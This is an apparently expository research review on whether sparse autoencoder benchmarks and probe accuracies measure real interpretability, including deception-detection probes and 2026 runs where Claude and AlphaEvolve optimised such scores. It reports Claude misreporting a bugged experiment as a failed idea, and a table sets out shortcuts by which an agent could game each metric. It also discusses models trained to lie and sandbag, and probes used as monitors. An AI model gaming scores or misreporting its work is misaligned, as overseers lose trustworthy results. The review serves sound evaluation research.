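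The results also depended on the language model. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR when tested on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups poorly. These disagreements show that the metrics measure different things, but they don't show which metrics to trust.

### How much the scores vary by chance

Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited five of its original metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, leaving out loss recovered, absorption and unlearning. He also audited sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe more carefully.

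He first scored the same public SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column below shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be for chance alone to produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. The TPP value comes from Chanin's formula, which multiplies the standard deviation between runs by 3.93.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
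| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents switched off | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the difference needed is larger than the average score. Assuming normally distributed noise, an agent that scored 100 equally good SAEs and kept the best result would roughly double its TPP score by luck alone. The same selection would add only about 0.003 to its sae-probes score.

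### Scores during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals. Most scores rose during training, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test switched off 50 or more latents. At the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. An agent rewarded on SCR could therefore have earned a higher reward by stopping training early.

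Training on the SAE loss can make some features worse, as absorption shows, so a falling score is not quite as clear a sign of a bad metric as Chanin takes it to be. Determining whether the metric is at fault requires knowing the true features.

He also tested whether the metrics can distinguish similar SAEs, which is what researchers usually need. He trained four Matryoshka SAE designs from three random starts each. The designs differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Design differences accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. The rest came from the random start and from fluctuations during training. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes.

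Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable metric in the audit, yet even with one latent, SAE design accounted for only 27% of the variation in its scores. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings also fell from 0.44 on the four very different SAEs to 0.08 on the four similar ones.

Reconstruction error gave by far the steadiest rankings, which makes it a tempting reward despite its faults.

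### Comparison with known features

Chanin checked the scores against known true features by training 35 SAEs on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench and rebuilding three of the tests there. Automated interpretability and RAVEL have not been checked this way, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model. Chanin compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with the ranking by MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

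SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents switched off and −0.64 with 500 switched off. Even with 10 latents, it ranked a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. An agent that started from the perfect SAE could have raised the SCR score by making the SAE worse. The correlation also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features were active, though he used only five trained SAEs for each variation.

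TPP's ranking at its standard setting was unrelated to quality (correlation −0.03). Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins were on these metrics. Their wins on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL still support the general finding that reconstruction does not predict the other scores.

Sparse probing did much better. With 16 latents, its correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on whether the concept was a single feature or a combination of several. But it would be a weak target for an agent on single features, where almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 even though their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The agent would soon gain nothing from finding better features. Sparse probing also doesn't penalise latents that are active too often, because the probe can learn to ignore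 weak activations. F1 does penalise them, and sparse probing's correlation with F1 on single features was −0.22.

### SAEs with random parts

In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE. Each latent still activated on the same texts but added a different latent's direction to the reconstruction. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell to about zero. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. The shuffled SAE would be useless for steering, yet the most reliable metric in the audit gives it about the same score as the original.

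Korznikov and colleagues went further and trained SAEs in which some parts stayed random. They used three controls:

- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder fixes at random the direction that each latent responds to, while the decoder and the activation thresholds can learn.

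Their summary compares these controls with fully trained SAEs and reports 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. Those figures come from more than one control, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
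|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single control matched the trained SAE on every metric. The 0.69 on sparse probing came from the frozen decoder, whose random directions followed the overall spread of the model's real activations. The 0.73 on editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, and the 0.87 on interpretability probably did too, since the detailed results give 0.88 for that control.

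"Soft-frozen" latents can also learn more than the name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can point that component anywhere in the remaining dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304-dimensional activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, but a soft-frozen one can reach about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to edit the model.

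Their results fit this explanation. They tightened the limit on cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, which shrinks the learned component from 0.60 to 0.44 and 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. It was 0.56 with the same kind of random start and no learning in the decoder. The small steps could be noise, but the frozen decoder was significantly worse than the trained one. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on cause and nearly 1 on isolation, for an average near 0.5, so 0.56 is a weak score. The causal editing result therefore does not show that random directions work as well as learned ones.

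Freezing the encoder is the relevant control for interpretability and sparse probing, since Chanin's shuffling shows that neither score depends on the decoder. Both decoder controls left the encoder free to learn, so they are the wrong comparison for these scores. The SAE with a frozen encoder did worse than the trained SAE, scoring 0.64 on sparse probing against 0.72, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

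Even so, 0.64 is high for an SAE whose latents respond to random directions. Guessing would give 0.50, so the frozen encoder achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents a few will match almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing selects those. Chanin similarly found that a random SAE scored 0.745 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the public SAE with the same L0.

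The trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two language models and several layers and architectures, so the metrics do respond to learning. But an SAE can get much of its score without learning what its latents should respond to, so a high score alone is weak evidence that its features are meaningful.

### SAEs for random language models

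Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the models before any training. They then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations and used an automated method to score how interpretable 100 latents from each SAE were.

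In many cases, the scores were similar to those for the trained models. The gap was wider for small models than for large ones. Scores dropped to about chance only in a further control, where the model received a new random vector each time a word occurred.

That control suggests an explanation. A random network still represents each word consistently, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". A description of such a latent can predict when it will be active, so the high score fairly measures how predictable the latent is, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

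The scoring procedure may also help explain why trained and random models score similarly. The automatic description of the "trainers" latent mentions people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations, but the texts that activate it most include an advertisement for Asics shoes. Heap and colleagues also trained some SAEs on Pythia-1B with very small dictionaries and only four active latents. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction but had about the same interpretability scores. If the procedure doesn't detect that difference, it might not detect the difference between trained and random models either. The team used a single language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write and test the descriptions, and a stronger one might better distinguish trained models from random ones.

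Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained models from random ones with another measurement, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while in random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had many latents that responded to a variety of words and still had accurate descriptions. However, spread would be a bad reward by itself because it was consistently high in the control with new random vectors, where the latents meant nothing.

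### What an agent could do to raise each score

The scoring rules leave an agent considerable freedom. For each metric, the table gives one way to raise the score without finding better features:

| Metric | A possible shortcut |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Use latents that mix features or fit accidental overlaps between them |
| Automated interpretability | Fill the dictionary with latents for single words, and make the others never activate, since the test skips inactive latents |
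| Sparse probing and sae-probes | Train one latent on the labels for each tested concept, and leave the other latents and the whole decoder random |
| Absorption | Train 26 latents to detect first letters, and ignore absorption everywhere else |
| RAVEL | Train latents only on the attributes of cities and Nobel laureates that appear in the test |
| Unlearning | Build one latent for all of biology, so that the edit removes harmless knowledge along with the dangerous kind |
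| SCR | Stop training early, or replace good features with worse ones |
| TPP | Score many similar SAEs and report the luckiest |

Several of these shortcuts work because the tests cover so few concepts. An agent could dedicate one latent to each of the 113 sae-probes datasets and use less than 0.2% of a dictionary with 65,000 latents. Testing on concepts the agent has not seen would prevent this, but the agent could still neglect the decoder or fill the dictionary with single words.

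Combining the metrics would make some shortcuts harder, since a random decoder wouldn't affect the sae-probes score but would ruin the RAVEL score. Karvonen and colleagues advise against a combined score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. An agent would also focus on whichever metric was easiest to raise.

A designer could instead reward only the part of a score that exceeds a randomised control. On ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the trained SAE beat the frozen encoder by 0.08, little more than twice the smallest reliable difference of 0.035. An agent could not detect small improvements without averaging many runs. On sae-probes with five latents, the trained SAE beat a random SAE by 0.136, and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.008. This leaves much more room to measure progress, at least in what the latents respond to.

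## What does a probe's accuracy show about a model?

The most reliable SAE benchmark in Chanin's audit scores a dictionary by how well probes work on its latents. Researchers more often train probes directly on a model's activations and treat the probes' accuracy as a finding about the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviewed the uses and weaknesses of probing.

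For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe turns an activation *h* into a probability:

*p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))*

Training sets the direction *w* and the constant *b*, while the model stays fixed. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and training a probe for Texas cities gave *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −1. If the activation for Houston is (2, 1), then *w·h + b* = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe gives a probability of 0.73 that Houston is in Texas. If the activation for Oakland is (1, 2), the sum is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18.

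People use a probe's accuracy on held-out cities to support three claims, each of which needs its own test: that the activations contain the information, that the model uses it, and that the probe will recognise Texas cities in other kinds of text.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A language model's activations usually preserve most of the input, so a powerful enough probe with enough training data can compute almost any property of the input from them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than how the model organises its information.

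Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo did not learn these tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

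| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

An agent rewarded for accuracy would pick the 1,000-unit probe to gain a tenth of a point. It could gain more on Hewitt and Liang's other task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Replacing the simplest probe with one with two hidden layers raised accuracy from 89.0% to 93.9%, but also raised accuracy on random answers from 82.4% to 92.0%. An agent free to choose the probe could gain those five points without learning anything new about ELMo.

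Rewarding selectivity would create a different problem, because an agent could improve its score by making the probe worse at memorising. Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity by 12 points, although the activations were the same and accuracy hardly changed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control is an unnatural task, since its best solution is pure memorisation, whereas a real tagger must recognise "love" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked the least selective by this measure but the most selective by the paper's other tests.

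Controls are more informative when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

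Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort the probe needs. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending it costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when *p* is 0.99. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

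*L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)*

where *t₁* is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *pᵢ* comes from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

A probe can learn a regular pattern from a few examples, after which the remaining labels take few bits to send, but it needs many examples to memorise random tags. On one ELMo layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but sending the labels took 96,000 bits for parts of speech and 515,000 bits for random tags. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for parts of speech (93.7%), but the parts of speech still took fewer bits to send.

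Voita and Titov found that description length, unlike accuracy, was stable across ten probe settings, so an agent would gain little by enlarging the probe. The evaluator would still have to fix the probe's starting weights and training procedure. Otherwise the agent could submit a probe already trained on English grammar, and the description length would be short for reasons that have little to do with the model.

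### Information that the model does not use

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is available. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on ordinary sentences and 50% for guessing.

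Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a related experiment, starting from random vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. So a network can carry information simply because its inputs contained it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing the property and observing the model's behaviour. They trained a linear probe on activations from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before any deletion, and compared the drop with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions.

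| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | BERT's accuracy without the property (%) | BERT's accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe easily identified where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may still use phrase starts in earlier layers, since this test changed only the final one. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions.

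The damage to a model's performance from removing the information a probe detects would be a better reward than probe accuracy, but an agent could increase it by deleting more directions than necessary. To remove information about grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it almost as far, to 12%. Subtracting the damage from random deletion helps only if the removal is precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletion did more harm than the original method in two of three tests, and that two newer removal methods avoided this.

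### Deception probes in new settings

Safety researchers want probes that detect lies that were not in the probes' training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained one probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, while the model repeated facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They trained another on stories in which a character had a reason to lie. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false positives.

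*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that that figure depended on an error in setting the threshold. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing data fell to 73.2%. An automated metric with the same error would have rewarded an agent for performance the probe did not have.

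A probe can perform worse on data it was not trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for a smaller Llama model on role-playing data and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.87 for detecting when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.71 for detecting when it hid the trading in a report, and 0.61 for detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe had learned a direction that did not transfer well.

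Interpretation helped to find a better probe. Yoo and Skapars split the role-playing activations into 100 directions and had a language model describe each direction from example texts, then rate how likely it was to apply beyond them. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions reached 0.88 on the insider trading report but improved only to 0.66 on sandbagging.

Researchers can learn more about what such probes respond to by separating lying from the things that usually accompany it. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like AI misbehaviour, tested the two Llama probes on text with no intent to deceive. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or recited an actor's line. When the model translated or paraphrased a lie, false positive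 rates were below 36%. The probes may therefore be detecting falsehood or a role-playing context. Their makers had already acknowledged that the probes might respond to the topic of deception.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes differently. Language models answered factual questions both normally and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most probes distinguished the true answers from the false ones, but they could have done so by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the true and false answers followed the same instruction, the AUROC of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Cooney and colleagues had designed another of the probes, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", and its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

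One cause was a confusion between honesty and obedience. In another test, the model was told to answer sums in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so the true answer broke the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception worked poorly or backwards on most other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions where the instruction required a false answer. It scored 1.00 on the brackets test and 0.98 on the flat-earther type of test. The brackets result was expected, because they had designed the training data to remove that confusion. They expect other confusions to remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific confusions but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

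These two studies disagree about whether a character's false claims count as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies because they contradict the model's default answers. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant character's false beliefs as honest because the model is not trying to fool anyone. A probe could score well on both datasets only by distinguishing between very similar cases that the two teams labelled differently. An agent rewarded on either dataset would learn that team's definition of deception.

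Labels are even harder to establish when the lie comes from training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. One underperformed on maths questions in English. The models acknowledged the behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers, which is evidence that they knew the answers were false. The honest-or-dishonest probe, retrained for each model, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt but only 0.52 on the trained-in lies. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.) Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold, set using ordinary conversations, no longer separated them.

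### Detecting a property and explaining it

A monitor mainly needs to catch dangerous cases in realistic data unlike its training data, whatever it responds to. It does not have to explain anything. Cooney and colleagues similarly consider lie detectors plausible as one of several auditing tools, even if they detect only something correlated with lying. But they consider the detectors far from reliable enough to establish what a model believes.

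When a probe is used as a monitor, the choice of metric matters as much as the choice of data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial examples of requests where a bad answer could cause serious harm. On six other datasets, five of them natural text, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 with about a millionth of the compute a separate language model would need. Yet at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes requests.

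If 100 of 10,000 requests are high-stakes, this probe would catch 43 and raise 99 false alarms. That might be acceptable for a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a stronger model, but not for a system that blocks users. One false alarm came from a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and removing the word "emergency" fixed it. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance, so an agent building monitors could make real progress with a score based on such data. The evaluator would have to choose the false positive rate and keep the test data hidden.

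The same score is weak evidence for an explanation. If a direction represents deception, it should respond to a lie told in an unfamiliar way but not to an actor reciting a line. Changing the activations along that direction should probably also change the model's behaviour, although Gupta and colleagues point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for steering it. An agent that offers a probe as an explanation could therefore state in advance which cases the probe should ignore, and the evaluator could reward the agent for being right about cases it had no chance to train on.

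## What happened when AI systems optimised these scores?

The previous sections described how an agent could raise a score without improving anything. In 2026, several teams published searches in which an AI system optimised such a score over many attempts. Two of these searches were reported in enough detail to trace where the gains came from. Claude redesigned an SAE in one, and a Google DeepMind system designed probes in the other.

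### Claude's runs on SynthSAEBench

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a March 2026 post, Chanin describes running Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop with a GPU and a file of instructions. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE (which took about 20 minutes), scored it on SynthSAEBench and wrote a report. Because the benchmark's true features are known, Claude could directly optimise how closely its SAEs matched them. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas in the file but otherwise left Claude alone.

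F1, which measures how well the latents detect features, rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day it reached 0.97, the same score as the supervised probes. MCC, which compares the latents' directions with the true ones, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. To estimate how high MCC could go with a perfect encoder, Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions, the same number as in Claude's SAEs, on the true feature activations. That decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87, so Claude had closed about two thirds of the gap between the starting score and what seems achievable with ordinary training.

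Five changes produced these gains:

| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active latents and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Let the smaller Matryoshka dictionaries learn only from their own errors and those of the full dictionary | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from him |
| Correct the encoder's first answer once (the LISTA encoder) | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
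| Give more weight to activations with a large error | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
| Sort latents so that the most frequently active ones fill the smallest Matryoshka dictionaries | Chanin |

Chanin had never heard of the method in the 2010 paper, and he credits it with a few percentage points of improvement. The extra weight on large errors helped very little.

### Why one correction helped and more did not

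An ordinary encoder computes each latent by comparing the activation with one direction, so a latent also responds to other features whose directions overlap with its own. An older algorithm called ISTA deals with this in repeated rounds. Each round reconstructs the activation, adjusts the latents to reduce the error, and sets weak latents to zero. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed LISTA, a neural network whose layers imitate these rounds with learned weights. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), 10 to 20 such layers can match more than 100 rounds of a hand-designed method.

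Claude kept the usual encoder and added a single round:

*p = E(h − b) + e*, and *z* = the strongest entries of *p*

*p′ = p + 0.3 E(h − ĥ)*, and *z′* = the strongest entries of *p′*

Here *ĥ* is the reconstruction from the first answer *z*, and *z′* is the final answer.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, and the activation is (1, 0), so only the first feature is present. The encoder first gives 1 for the correct latent and 0.6 for the false one. Together they reconstruct (1.36, 0.48), which is too large. The correction lowers the correct latent to 0.89 and the false one to 0.42. Since only the strongest latents stay active, a latent whose feature is present is now more likely to replace the false one.

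A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with separate learned weights for each, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. Chanin suspects that extra corrections give the SAE more ways to exploit correlations and accidental overlaps between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had drawn the same conclusion from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which also encode in steps.

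Another possible cause is the code printed in the post. ISTA subtracts each new reconstruction from the original activation, but this code subtracts it from the remainder left by the previous round. In the example, a second round of ISTA would change the correct latent from 0.89 to 0.85, while the printed code would cut it to 0.44. Training might adapt to this, but if the experiments used the same code, they do not show that proper ISTA refinement stops helping after one round.

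In a comment on the post, Bart Bussmann reported that his own Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task two weeks earlier. Their method compares each active latent with the part of the activation that the other latents don't explain, and removes the latent if the match is too weak. In the example, the correct latent already explains the whole activation, so the method removes the false one. In total, it removed about a third of the active latents.

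This score is higher than the supervised probes' score, so 0.97 was not a true ceiling. A linear probe tests for one feature at a time. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple statistical model that when features overlap, comparing the activation with one fixed direction cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present. That probability also depends on which other features could explain the same activation. A score above a supervised baseline is therefore not in itself a sign of cheating.

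### Do the gains carry over to language models?

Chanin tried Claude's changes on language models and could not confirm that they helped. With the correction set to 0.3, as in the formula, the SAEs seemed to break. With a weaker correction, he could not distinguish a gain from noise, and some SAEBench metrics often improved while others got worse. He estimated that testing one change properly could easily cost more than $1,000 in compute. He thinks sorting the latents by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but suspects that Claude tuned some of the other changes too closely to one artificial model.

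The nearest later evidence comes from Vafaii and colleagues, a team that includes Chanin. Their design, BeFOND, has no trained encoder. It estimates how likely each feature is to be present and repeatedly lowers the estimate for features whose evidence others already explain. It also changes how the directions are learned, so that rare features do not learn more slowly just because they seldom occur. BeFOND beat the other designs on SynthSAEBench. The team then tested it on Gemma-2-2B with about 524,000 latents and the same amount of training data for every design:

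| Design | sae-probes, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best ordinary SAE on each metric | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Another iterative design | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND beat the ordinary SAEs by 0.015 and 0.079, well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.004 that Chanin measured for each metric. It also beat public SAEs trained on 160 times as much data, though its repeated steps need more computation. So refinement can help on a real language model, and progress on SynthSAEBench can carry over to real models.

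The team did not test Claude's encoder, so this does not validate it. The other iterative design did worse than the ordinary SAEs, so repetition alone is not enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* similarly reports that giving a trained SAE an iterative encoder did not close the gap in recovering features, because the SAE had already learned poor directions.

### Good ideas that an agent throws away

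Claude was also overconfident about its own results. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing the idea, but Claude reported that the idea did not work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also tended to build on its first successes instead of trying very different ideas.

Agents can also misread an experiment that runs correctly. In SAEScientist-Bench, Claude Opus 5 looked for a latent that represents Portuguese and wrote sensible test texts. Tan and colleagues report that the latent it chose responded more strongly to the English text (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Claude submitted it anyway and scored 13.9 overall on that task, compared with 95.0 for the expert's latent.

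Scoring the final answer on new data catches a bad choice like this one, but it misses good ideas that the agent discarded because of a bug, since nobody scores discarded ideas. An agent can therefore report only real gains and still be wrong about what does not work.

### AlphaEvolve's search for probes

The second search, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), was for probes that could flag requests for help with cyberattacks by reading the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was that a harmful request may sit inside a prompt of up to a million tokens. Training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

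AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs. It scores each new program automatically and shows the model the best ones as examples for the next round. In this experiment, it started from an attention probe, which scores every token and averages those scores using learned weights. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and scored each one by combining its false alarms and missed attacks on validation data, which the probes had not been trained on.

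By this measure, the search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. Early on, it found that a probe should use the highest token score instead of the average, so that a long stretch of harmless code cannot dilute the signal. The researchers had already thought of this themselves. The final program added more complicated steps, such as using the lowest scores as well as the highest.

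The gain was smaller in the paper's main comparison, which weighted the errors differently and used more training data. The error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53% for AlphaEvolve's final design, a reduction of 28%. Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement in the search came from "climbing randomness". A probe's accuracy depends partly on its random starting weights, and the search favoured designs that happened to get good ones. Testing each design from several random starts reduced the problem.

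Some of the gain was real. To compare two designs fairly, the team trained each from 100 random starts, kept the run with the lowest validation error, and used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat the other on the test data. AlphaEvolve's final design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time. It was about even with the team's own best-tested design, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The team's design won 51% of the time.

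The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts that test whether a monitor can be evaded. In early runs, some candidate prompts crashed the servers that ran the evaluation, and the scoring code counted a missing response as a success. The researchers changed the code to count it as a failure. They found that surprising failures like this were common. An interpretability score would have the same weakness if its code gave credit when a test failed to run.

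### How much can luck add?

Suppose that 2,500 candidates are equally good and that each is scored once, with independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best score will then be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Chanin's audit of SAEBench gives the noise for two metrics:

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Apparent gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.07 |
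| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The winner on TPP would seem almost 80% better than a typical candidate without being any better. On sae-probes, the winner of the same search would seem less than 1% better.

These figures are rough. Chanin estimated each standard deviation from five scores of a single SAE, so the true noise could easily be twice as large. The estimates also leave out the variation between SAEs trained from different random starts, and including it would make luck more important. But programs in a real search are often small modifications of one another. If their errors are similar, the search has fewer independent chances of producing a lucky score.

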